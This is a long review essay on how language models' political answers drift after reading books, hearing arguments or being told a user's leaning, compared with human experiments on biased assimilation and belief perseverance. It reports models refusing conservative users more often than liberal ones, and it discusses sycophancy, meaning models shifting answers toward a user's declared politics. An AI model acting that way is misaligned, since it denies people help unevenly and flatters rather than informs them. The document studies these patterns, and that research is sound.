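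That caution is justified, because the survey questions and the loaded questions differed in more than their wording. Suppose the loaded set drew answers 0.255 points closer to the progressive side however it was worded. Each kind of wording would then have had an effect of 0.485 points, and the whole asymmetry would come from the choice of questions.

Another part of the study avoids this problem by keeping the question fixed and changing a short description of the user. The table shows how many points each model moved toward the user's side, on the same scale, compared with its answers to an ideologically neutral user.

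| Model | Liberal user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Command A | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Six of the eight models moved further for the liberal user, so the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. Claude Haiku 5.5's figures need some care because it initially refused to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones (25.5% against 16.2%).

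This is hard to reconcile with the audit by Törnberg and Schimmel, in which all six models moved further for a conservative asker. The two studies used different models and questions, and they also measured movement from different starting points. Törnberg and Schimmel started from an unnamed asker, while the other study started from a user described as neutral. Models might give more moderate answers to a user described as neutral, which would leave them more room to move left. This difference in room to move could explain both results, though neither study tested it.

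### Reading, arguing and obeying

The difference in tasks may explain part of the conflict with the reading experiment. Geng and colleagues had the models read a book without anyone arguing with them about it, so a conservative book could fill the context with conservative text without the model writing a word against it. In a debate, the model replies to every message. If it rejects a conservative argument in the first turn, that rejection stays in the context and may make another one more likely. When a coding agent is given a rule that conflicts with its training defaults, the comments can make it more likely to follow the defaults.

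Differences between the measures explain more of the conflict. Shifts after reading measure movement from a baseline, while final adoption also includes agreement that was there from the start. A shift in percentage points also depends on how many opposing answers a model gave initially, unlike a conversion rate.

Dividing each net shift after reading by the room available makes the two kinds of study more comparable. Claude Sonnet 4 covered 14% of its available distance to the left after progressive books and 7% of its distance to the right after conservative ones. The figures were 26% and 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37% and 4% for Grok 4, and 14% and 1% for GPT-OSS-120B. So at least four of the six models covered a larger share of the available distance when moving toward the side they already favoured, much as the models did in the debates. GPT-5 did the opposite, covering 6% of the distance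 to the left and 9% to the right.

The exposure curve would also change shape if models converted faster toward the side they already favour. The headroom formula used the same rate for both directions. In an invented example with different rates, a model has 20 points of room to move left and 80 to move right. Each 5,000 tokens of left-leaning text converts half of the remaining conservative answers, while the same amount of right-leaning text converts 5% of the remaining progressive ones.

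| Exposure | Shift left after progressive reading | Shift right after conservative reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 10.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 20,000 tokens | 18.8 points | 14.8 points |
| 80,000 tokens | 20.0 points | 44.8 points |

The progressive curve rises early and flattens, while the conservative curve keeps climbing. The model would therefore seem more responsive to progressive text in a short test and to conservative text in a long one. This could reconcile the results from five-turn debates with those from 80,000-word books, although it doesn't fit Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that a single sentence about the asker moved their models further right.

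A preference for congruent content also does not resolve an earlier difficulty. Under this explanation, the progressive curve flattens only once a model has run out of conservative answers, but GPT-5 still had most of its conservative answers left. GPT-5 is also the only one of the five models that covered a smaller share of the available distance to the left than to the right. The preference therefore explains GPT-5 least well, and GPT-5 is the model whose net shifts best fit the headroom account.

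## Whether the pattern resembles biased assimilation and belief perseverance in people

People also respond unequally to evidence for and against their views. Psychologists have studied two forms of this: biased assimilation, or judging evidence as stronger when it supports one's views, and belief perseverance, or keeping a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. The human experiments measured how people rated evidence and what they believed after a retraction. The reading experiment measured neither, although a left-leaning model that soon stops responding to progressive books, or resists conservative arguments, looks a little like a partisan.

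### The death-penalty experiment

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two fictitious studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, report in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that the original researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half of them for the death penalty and half against.

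Each student read a card with one study's result, then reported on a scale from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their views. Next, they read a description of the study's methods and its critics' objections. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining their answers, and reported again how far their views had changed. Then they did the same with the opposing study.

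Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 for convincingness and the other −1.8, while opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. Because opponents rated their own side's study close to zero, their bias was mostly harshness toward the study they disagreed with. The table shows the average changes that students reported in their attitude to the death penalty. Positive numbers mean a move in favour.

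| What the students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-deterrence study, result only | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Anti-deterrence study, result only | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Pro-deterrence study, with details and criticism | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Anti-deterrence study, with details and criticism | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When supporters and opponents of the death penalty read only a study's results, both groups shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. They moved apart only after reading the details, when supporters reported that a study with evidence against deterrence had made them more favourable to the death penalty. Across the two studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points in favour and opponents 1.7 points against. Lord and colleagues called this attitude polarization.

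Edwards and Smith (1996) found a likely mechanism in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. People in their two experiments spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. Such a reader can find much more to object to in a page of methods and criticism than in a one-line result.

### Harsh ratings and ordinary updating

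Later studies have replicated the biased ratings more consistently than the polarization. When Guess and Coppock gave the same kind of materials to 118 people in 2014, supporters again found the study on their own side more convincing, by 4.1 points, and so did opponents, by 2.2. Both groups also reported moving further apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, along with polarization in the changes people reported on capital punishment. But people may be poor judges of how much they have changed. Researchers can instead measure attitudes before and after and take the difference, and Guess and Coppock say that no replication using this direct measure has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), however, say in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that genuine polarization does occur, but infrequently.

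The choice of scale may explain part of this disagreement. Lord and colleagues chose students with strong views, who would already have been near one end of an ordinary attitude scale. They had little room to become more extreme on that scale, but they could still report a change on a scale that asked how much their views had shifted.

The original design also had no control group. Every student read both studies, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of either study alone. Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly varying how much evidence people saw for each side, in experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. In the minimum-wage experiment, the largest number of videos in favour of an increase raised Democrats' preferred wage by $1.51, and the largest number against lowered it by $1.38. For Republicans, the figures were $0.80 higher and $1.05 lower. Each party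 responded slightly more to videos supporting its usual side, but the differences are well within the margin of error.

Backlash, in which evidence pushes people away from the view it supports, was almost absent. It appeared in one estimate for gun control, among people who thought the issue unimportant, and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

People can judge a study that contradicts their view harshly and still shift toward its finding. A perfectly fair reader would do the same. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that executions deter murder and thinks any given study has an even chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one gets it half the time. If the study finds deterrence, Bayes' rule raises the reader's confidence that it is sound to 60%. If it finds none, that confidence falls to 34%, because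 unsound studies are more likely to produce surprising results. Yet both results carry the same weight as evidence about deterrence. Each changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, in opposite directions, so the reader goes from 80% to 90% sure of deterrence after a study that finds it and to 63% after one that doesn't.

This reader gives the uncongenial study a worse mark and moves further because of it. A gap in ratings is therefore weak evidence that someone resists the other side, unless the gap is bigger than their prior beliefs justify. (The fair reader would also be back at 80% after both studies, so the example doesn't justify polarization. That requires a further disagreement, for instance about whether a source is wrong more often than right. Two ideal reasoners who disagree about that can move in opposite directions on the same report.)

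### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) describes how participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and received scores unrelated to their performance. The researchers then explained that the scores were meaningless. Participants understood this, but those who had received good scores still rated their ability higher and expected to do better next time. Ross and colleagues also found substantial perseverance among observers who had overheard both the scores and the explanation.

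Anderson and colleagues extended this from beliefs about a person to beliefs about the world. Stanford students read about one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one. In half the booklets the successful man preferred risky choices, and in the other half he preferred cautious ones. Some students explained in writing the link they had noticed. The researchers then told them that the cases were fictitious, that other students had received the opposite cases, and that they themselves did not know the true relationship.

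The table shows results from the second experiment, which had 60 students. Each figure is the percentage of risky choices that students expected from successful firefighters on new dilemmas, minus the percentage they expected from unsuccessful ones.

| Condition | Cases favouring risk | Cases favouring caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explanation written, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
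| Debriefing, no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

About 45% of the gap remained after debriefing, and about 84% remained if the students had first written an explanation. The second figure is rough because the students in the comparison group wrote no explanations. Someone who has worked out why daring helps a firefighter still has that reason after the cases are discredited. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason kept more of their belief than those who only restated the cases, though the second experiment did not clearly confirm this.

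Anderson and colleagues accept that some perseverance is rational. A fictitious case might remind someone of genuine evidence, and people with well-supported beliefs would be foolish to drop them at every challenge. But these students had only two cases to go on, and they ended up with opposite beliefs depending on which booklet they got, so at least some of them must have kept too much of their belief.

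The first experiment also included students who saw no evidence about success, and they already expected successful firefighters to take more risks, by 19.4 points. Compared with this group, cases favouring risk moved students 22.4 points, of which 12.3 remained after debriefing. Cases favouring caution moved them 30.3 points, of which 24.9 remained. The cases that went against what students already expected therefore had the larger effect both before and after debriefing, which is the same direction as the reading result. But the groups had only 10 to 20 students, and Anderson and colleagues describe the effects as roughly symmetrical.

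### Predictions for a left-leaning model

If a left-leaning model showed biased assimilation, it would rate a conservative study as weaker than a progressive study with the same methods, by more than its baseline could justify. It would also give the conservative study less weight, so the effect of conservative reading on the log-odds scale would shrink from E to wE, where w is below 1.

In the earlier example of a 51-question model, equally strong evidence moved the answers 5.3 points right or 2.6 points left. If the model gave conservative evidence half its proper weight, the shift to the right would fall to 1.9 points, and the imbalance would reverse. Discounting that evidence by a little over a third would make the two shifts equal. GPT-5 moved about five times as far right as left, so if it discounts conservative books, some other influence outweighs the discount. Gemini 2.5 Pro and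 Grok 4 moved further left than right, which fits a discount but also fits many explanations that don't involve judging evidence.

The discount would also change the shape of the exposure curve. If evidence grows with the square root of length, a model that gives conservative text half weight needs four times as much of it to reach the same point, so its conservative curve would start low and keep rising for longer. Biased assimilation could therefore contribute to the prolonged rise in GPT-5's shifts after conservative reading, as unequal conversion rates could, although it predicts the wrong size for those shifts. It doesn't explain why the shifts stop growing early after progressive reading.

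Belief perseverance means that a belief survives the loss of its evidence, so it doesn't predict whether a model's answers will plateau. In the reading experiment, the book stayed in the context and nobody told the model that it was false, so the model still had its evidence when its answers stopped changing. A test of perseverance would have to retract what the model had read and then compare its answers with the baseline. If the belief persevered, two models that had read opposite texts should still differ after the retraction, as the two groups of students did.

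Deleting a book from a model's context also removes the book's effect completely, which isn't possible with a person. Belief perseverance can occur only if something remains, such as the book itself with a notice that it is unreliable, or text that the model wrote in response to it. The models in the reading experiment had written summaries, which would remain if the book were deleted. Writing a summary is probably closer to restating the firefighter cases than to explaining them, so the human results give only a weak reason to expect a summary to preserve a belief.

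### How models rate political arguments

No published study appears to have repeated the death-penalty experiment with language models by giving them matched studies on each side of a political question and measuring both how they rate the studies and how their positions change. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1979 experiment when describing biases in evaluating evidence, but its questions for that family of biases test social stereotypes.

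Ratings of political messages come somewhat closer to biased assimilation. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how likely they were to support real political messages, with a neutral prompt or while playing a left-leaning or right-leaning character. Playing a character pushed the ratings further apart, particularly for messages that used persuasion techniques. However, supporting a message is different from finding its evidence sound, and a model told to play a conservative may rate conservative messages highly only because it is following the instruction.

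In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for motivated reasoning, in which a person reasons toward a conclusion they want to reach. They gave the models the materials from four American experiments with 8,558 participants. Some participants had been told that they would have to justify their party affiliation, or that the parties were sharply divided on the issue. Others had received prompts meant to make them aim for accuracy. Where the human results differed by party, the researchers compared the models' responses with those of Democrats.

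The models didn't follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues measured similarity with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of results have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The models' averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.42. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in the analysis of all four experiments.

This is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning in models than it may seem. A model with no assigned identity has no party affiliation to justify, so a prompt about one may have no effect. Pate and colleagues added demographic descriptions in the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, and the models still failed to match people. But they acknowledge that earlier studies found something like motivated reasoning in models with personas, and they don't establish why the results differ.

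Their data also show why ratings of arguments can't substitute for measuring drift. Among people, average support for a policy closely followed how much stronger the arguments for it seemed than the arguments against it, with a tau of 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in another. Among the models, tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. A model might therefore change its position after reading conservative arguments it rates as weak, or keep its position after reading ones it rates as strong.

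### Keeping a previous answer

The clearest evidence of resistance comes from logic puzzles with no political content. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models general rules about invented things, such as that members of one category normally have a certain property. They then introduced new facts one at a time, some supporting the current conclusion and some overturning it, and asked after each one whether the conclusion still followed. Because the words were invented, the models couldn't rely on facts learned in training.

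Sadhu and colleagues sorted the results by the model's own previous answer. When a model had just said "yes", they compared its accuracy on facts that supported the conclusion with its accuracy on facts that overturned it. They call the difference the bias gap.

| Model | Bias gap, rules with exceptions | Bias gap, categories within categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
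| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.1 almost never gave up a conclusion about a rule with exceptions. It was right 97% of the time when the new fact supported its answer but 3.5% of the time when the fact overturned it.

A model that repeated "yes" every time would have a gap of 1 without evaluating any evidence, so what looks like strong confirmation bias could be repetition. The comparison also covers only conclusions the model had accepted. It didn't include a matching test of a model that had said "no" and then received supporting evidence, so part of the gap could come from a preference for the word "yes".

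Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. When a fact overturned its answer, GPT-5-mini correctly chose "weakened" 95.4% of the time but changed the answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The models usually classified the contrary evidence correctly but kept their answers, which makes biased judgement a less likely explanation. People in the death-penalty experiments showed nearly the opposite pattern. They judged the opposing study harshly, but people randomly assigned to receive such evidence generally moved toward it.

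However, Gemma-4-31B's ability to label evidence depended on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the fact first and the conclusion second, the model's accuracy at spotting weakening facts fell from 97% to 26%. It may therefore have recognized these facts in the other order because it had just worked on the conclusion.

Political arguments and false claims can change answers that logic puzzles do not. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to persuade six models to give up correct answers to questions on facts, medicine and hateful speech. Llama 3.2-3B gave up nearly all of them, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first persuasive message. Its changes stopped early, even though the content was incongruent, because it had few answers left to change. The researchers also tried a system prompt that assigned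 the model a level of confirmation bias. Averaged over all models and subjects, the prompt changed the share of answers the models kept by only about one percentage point.

A result in *AMEL* could also look like partisan resistance, but the models may simply have judged more accurately after some practice. After a run of one-sided verdicts, they moved with the run on items whose correct answer matched it and against the run on items whose correct answer opposed it, so both movements were toward the correct answer. The paper labels these items "congruent" and "incongruent", but the labels refer to whether the run matched the correct answer, not whether it matched the model's baseline.

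### Looking for evidence

Confirmation bias also affects which evidence people look for. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and learn little, whereas 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. People whose first announced rule was correct had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first rule was wrong.

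In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this with eleven models and up to 45 turns. Without special prompts, the models found between 6% and 73% of the rules, and their ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Two prompts borrowed from human research generally helped. One told the model to propose a triple opposite in some respect to the last one, and the other told it to look for two complementary rules at once. Jhaveri and colleagues report that discovery rose from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match only the six models that reasoned before answering. In their results for all eleven, the average rose from about 32% to 39%, and the five models without extended reasoning did not improve on average.

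Looking for confirmation isn't always a mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues note that a test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. Looking for confirmation also wasn't the models' main problem. When the researchers turned on extended reasoning in three Qwen models, all three found more rules, even though a smaller share of their tests went against their current guess.

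Selective searching could have affected the web-research test, where the models chose their own sources, but not the reading test, where the researchers chose the books. An agent that mostly searched for material agreeing with its baseline would change fewer answers, which could be another reason research changed fewer stated beliefs than reading did. Nobody has checked whether the agents searched selectively.

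The term "confirmation bias" causes some confusion. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) uses it for a model that goes along with a leading question, such as one asking which health risks science has proved that the food additive MSG causes. Such a model adopts the questioner's assumption, which may well contradict its own baseline. Findings of this sort show susceptibility to context, and they count against the idea that a model defends what it already favours.

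### After a retraction

Tests of retraction mostly find the opposite of perseverance. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tell ten open models to choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody does. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement about priority and ask again. In half the cases B also has the highest score and remains the right choice, and in the other half another candidate should win.

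A model with belief perseverance would do well when B should stay and badly when B should go. The models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 46.7% when B should stay and 93.1% when B should go. When they wrongly dropped B, they did so because one reason for it no longer held, even though another still did. Some wrote explanations that treated losing priority as disqualifying the candidate.

The models differed widely around this average. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17.1% of the cases where it should have, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 91.1%. On average, the models overcorrected in the same way on two further sets of logic problems. On a fourth set, which involved tracking people and objects in short stories, they did slightly worse when the answer should change (56.4%) than when it should stay (64.5%), the pattern expected from perseverance. A short written explanation before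 the second answer removed that difference and reduced the overcorrection elsewhere. Instructions to reconsider the remaining evidence helped much less, raising accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in the cases where the answer should stay.

Park and colleagues tested premises that either support a conclusion or don't. A political book shifts many answers a little, and there may be no single sentence that causes any of those shifts, so telling a model to disregard the book is a less definite instruction than withdrawing a premise. If overcorrection carried over to books, a model told to disregard a conservative book might end up to the left of its baseline. No published study seems to have tested this or measured how much of the effect of long political reading remains after a retraction.

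Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that models can retract their own wrong answers but seldom do. They read and altered the models' internal activations and showed that a model tends not to retract an answer that it internally represents as correct. This resembles human stubbornness, but it isn't belief perseverance in the sense used here, because nobody had discredited the evidence behind the answer. Whatever produced the mistake may still be in the model's weights.

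### Curve, handling of evidence and cause

People may commonly show the same exposure curve, with an early stop after congenial reading and a long climb after uncongenial reading, but the experiments behind biased assimilation and belief perseverance provide no evidence of it because nobody in them read 80,000 words. Lord and colleagues gave each person two short studies, and Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment varied the number of studies only from zero to two on each side.

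The comparison works better for the handling of evidence, though only in some tasks. The closest match is the debates that Elbouanani and colleagues studied, where the political leaning of the reasons affected how models judged an argument and whether they changed their answers. In the logic puzzles, models recognised contrary evidence but failed to revise their answers. After retractions, most models tend to drop too much, whereas people tend to keep too much. "Biased assimilation" reasonably describes the debate result, but there is little reason to extend the term to the reading result, and "perseverance" fits neither.

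A shared cause is harder to support. In people, scrutiny seems to drive the bias. The two sides shifted their views in the same direction after reading only a result, but moved apart once they had details to criticise. In Qwen3-32B, more reasoning nearly eliminated the bias gap. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and only one model took the logic test in both modes, but if models were resisting evidence by arguing against it, one would not expect more reasoning to shrink the gap.

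A model's behaviour alone may not be enough to identify the cause. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), a study of how briefings shift the answers of models playing partisan characters, notes that associations learned in training could produce the same answers as a pull toward the assigned identity. The same problem arises when a model plays no character. Much of its training text was written by people who are harsh on opposing arguments, and it could reproduce the pattern of their replies without weighing the evidence as they did.

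## What pretraining and feedback training could have instilled

Training could have produced the uneven exposure curves in two ways. It could have given a model a left-leaning baseline, which leaves conservative books more answers to change, or it could have changed how strongly the model responds to each side's books. A left-leaning baseline alone doesn't easily explain why progressive drift stopped early, so an explanation based on training also has to account for how the model responds to the books.

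### Arguments the model has already read

A model could lean left because its pretraining text argues for progressive positions more often. Ceron and colleagues found 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the four pretraining datasets they sampled. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation between the stances in a dataset and the answers of the model trained on it was 0.88. But the four datasets correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training data about as well as its own. The correlation therefore can't show that any particular text caused the answers.

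If a model's training already included a book's arguments many times, its baseline should reflect them, and reading them again should cause little further drift. The progressive curve would then be low at every length, while the conservative curve would rise for as long as the book supplied unfamiliar arguments.

The imbalance looks too small for conservative arguments to have been rare in training. If only 1% of Olmo 3's four terabytes of pretraining text leaned right, that would still be 40 gigabytes, or about 80,000 long books. That much text would include most conservative arguments many times.

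The model's training data may also have included the books themselves. Geng and colleagues downloaded the texts from openly available websites, where a developer's web crawler could also have found them. The developers of the four models in the length test don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check. A model that recognised a book from its opening pages might respond as if it had the whole text in its context, in which case its curve would rise early and then level off.

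This fits the pattern for the progressive books, but only if the models knew Habermas and Sen much better than the two conservative books. That is plausible for *Mandate for Leadership*, which came out in 2023. It is less plausible for *The Conservative Mind*, the oldest of the four books, published in 1953, though scholars may have quoted and discussed the progressive books more.

### Reward models that favour one side

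A reward model that scores progressive answers higher would train a language model to give more of them. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the larger models had larger gaps. The left lean was strong on climate and energy, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher.

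Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the little political content in the data. The models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, so the political leanings of the people who rated responses may not fully explain this preference. Differences in writing style could explain the result for one of the four datasets, but the researchers found no good explanation for the other three.

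Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups and got a rather different result from Fulay and colleagues. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views poorly. Both studies included UltraRM and an OpenAssistant reward model, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two statements scored higher, whereas Elle measured how closely the scores across all the options matched the spread of a group's answers. A reward model that scores every option about equally will match a group whose members disagree, even if it scores left-leaning options slightly higher.

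The lean may also start before anyone collects preferences, because developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one rated variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The original pretrained models differed in the same way. The result shows that a lean in a reward model needn't come from its raters, although love and freedom aren't left-wing and right-wing values.

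What would such a lean do to an exposure curve? In the idealised mathematics of RLHF, which Christian and colleagues set out, training multiplies the base model's probability of an answer y to a prompt x by e^(β·r(x, y)) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward score and β is how strongly training pursues it. For a progressive answer P and a conservative answer C, this gives

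log [p(P|x) / p(C|x)] = log [p_base(P|x) / p_base(C|x)] + β [r(x, P) − r(x, C)]

A book is part of the prompt x. If the reward model favours P by the same amount whichever book the prompt contains, the last term is a constant. It moves the baseline left but doesn't change how far a book moves the log-odds.

Suppose the base model is evenly split and reward training raises its progressive answers to 80%. A book with evidence of 0.5 in log-odds would move the base model 12.2 points in either direction, but it would move the trained model 9.2 points right or 6.8 points left. A constant lean from reward training can make the shifts uneven, but on its own it adds nothing to the log-odds account. It also doesn't produce an early stop, which would require the reward difference to change with the book.

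### From the base model to the finished one

Comparing a base model with its finished version should show whether the political lean comes from pretraining or from later stages, but base models are bad at answering questions. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, most of which came out left of centre on most tests. Five base models landed near the centre, where random answers would also have put them. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, against 11% for the chat models. When software matched a base model's response to a permitted answer, human ratings agreed with the match only 56% of the time. Rozado called the base-model result inconclusive.

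Ceron and colleagues collected far more answers per question and found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, though more weakly and with no significant stance on two of the eight issues. Its post-training data contained a smaller share of political documents than its pretraining data, but those documents were more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in the fine-tuning data and by 4.46 to 1 in the preference data.

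Fine-tuning may mostly strengthen preferences that the base model already has. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked successive versions of Olmo 3.1 32B questions with one-word answers. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer among language models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning, and later training changed it little. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer at all. But direct measurements of the probabilities showed that the base model already ranked the common answers high, and that fine-tuning concentrated more probability on them. If political answers behave the same way, a weak lean in a base model could become a firm one without any new political opinions in the fine-tuning data.

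But the choice of fine-tuning data can matter a great deal. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and classified their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The drift they studied comes from changes to the weights, unlike drift in context. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions, left neutral answers almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

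Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training usually changed stances less, because the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets express nearly the same values. Some changes were still large. For example, one preference-training method, SimPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers, and trained models on sets with 0% to 100% Democratic answers. When the models answered without reasoning first, they exaggerated the political mix of their training data. For example, a training set with 70% Democratic answers typically produced a model that sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions in that set. When the models reasoned before answering, most of the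 exaggeration disappeared, but they still leaned the same way.

An early lean can also survive later correction. In the same experiments, a second round of fine-tuning on balanced data removed an existing lean, but direct preference optimization (DPO) on balanced data left it mostly in place. DPO is a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Smaller models also picked up some of a left-leaning or right-leaning model's politics when trained on its answers to general-knowledge or arithmetic problems. Developers often train on other models' output, which may be one reason models from different companies lean the same way.

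### A long text as a clue about the user

Training for approval can teach a model to give answers it expects the user to like, a habit known as sycophancy. The model might then take a conservative book in the context as a sign that the user is conservative. The difference r(x, P) − r(x, C) in the reward formula would now depend on the book, so training would change how the model responds to what it reads as well as its baseline.

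The title and first few pages usually reveal a book's politics, so sycophancy predicts that both curves rise early and then level off. The progressive curve should also be lower if, as Törnberg and Schimmel suspect, models already treat an unnamed user much as they treat a progressive one. Sycophancy fits the results for the progressive books well, but it fits those for the conservative books only if a longer excerpt makes the user seem more committed. That isn't obvious, since people also upload long books they have to review or disagree with.

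Elle's results give some reason to doubt that reward models teach this habit. Adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as their age or sex, hardly changed how well the reward models' scores matched the opinions of that person's group. Training on such scores would do little to reward a language model for adjusting its opinions to the user. But these were mostly small, open reward models from about 2023, and companies' own reward models may behave differently. The finished models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested did adjust to a user's declared politics, so they must have learned to do this at some stage of training.

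### The pull of a default character

Developers train a chat model to answer as a particular character, a helpful assistant. If that character leans progressive, it might pull the model's answers back whenever a book moves them away from that lean.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model keeps to the assistant character. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the models' internal activations. They then subtracted the average activations for all the roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The result is a direction called the assistant axis, and a response's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim a human life story or,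 in two of the three, to write in a mystical style.

Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations with a simulated user on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their default assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The researchers conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to that character.

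The movement doesn't look like something that builds up steadily. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just asked. (The latest message also reflects the conversation so far, so the history may still matter indirectly.)

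In the reading experiment, the models summarised a book and then answered survey questions. Similar bounded tasks kept Lu and colleagues' models near the assistant end, so reading a political book probably doesn't move a model out of the assistant character. Their study doesn't report political positions, so it doesn't show whether the character keeps political answers stable. *PoliticsBench* gives a little evidence that something does. Its eight models moved by no more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale over four stages of role-play, and in no consistent direction. But the scenarios weren't designed to push them to one side, so there may have been little pressure for a character to resist.

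A pull toward the model's baseline would stop drift early in both directions unless the pull were stronger after the model read progressive texts, and nothing in this account explains why it would be.

The default character might instead pull toward moderation. In Gemma, "moderate" was one of the traits closest to the default character, and "zealot" was one of the most distant roles. In a left-leaning model, such a pull would resist the drift caused by a progressive book, which moves the model further from the centre, and help the drift caused by a conservative book, which moves it toward the centre.

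### Training for political neutrality

Some developers, including Anthropic, deliberately train for balance, and ordinary instruction tuning also seems to make models more neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to respond to politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% in base Gemma to 22.1% in the tuned version, with smaller rises for Llama and Qwen.

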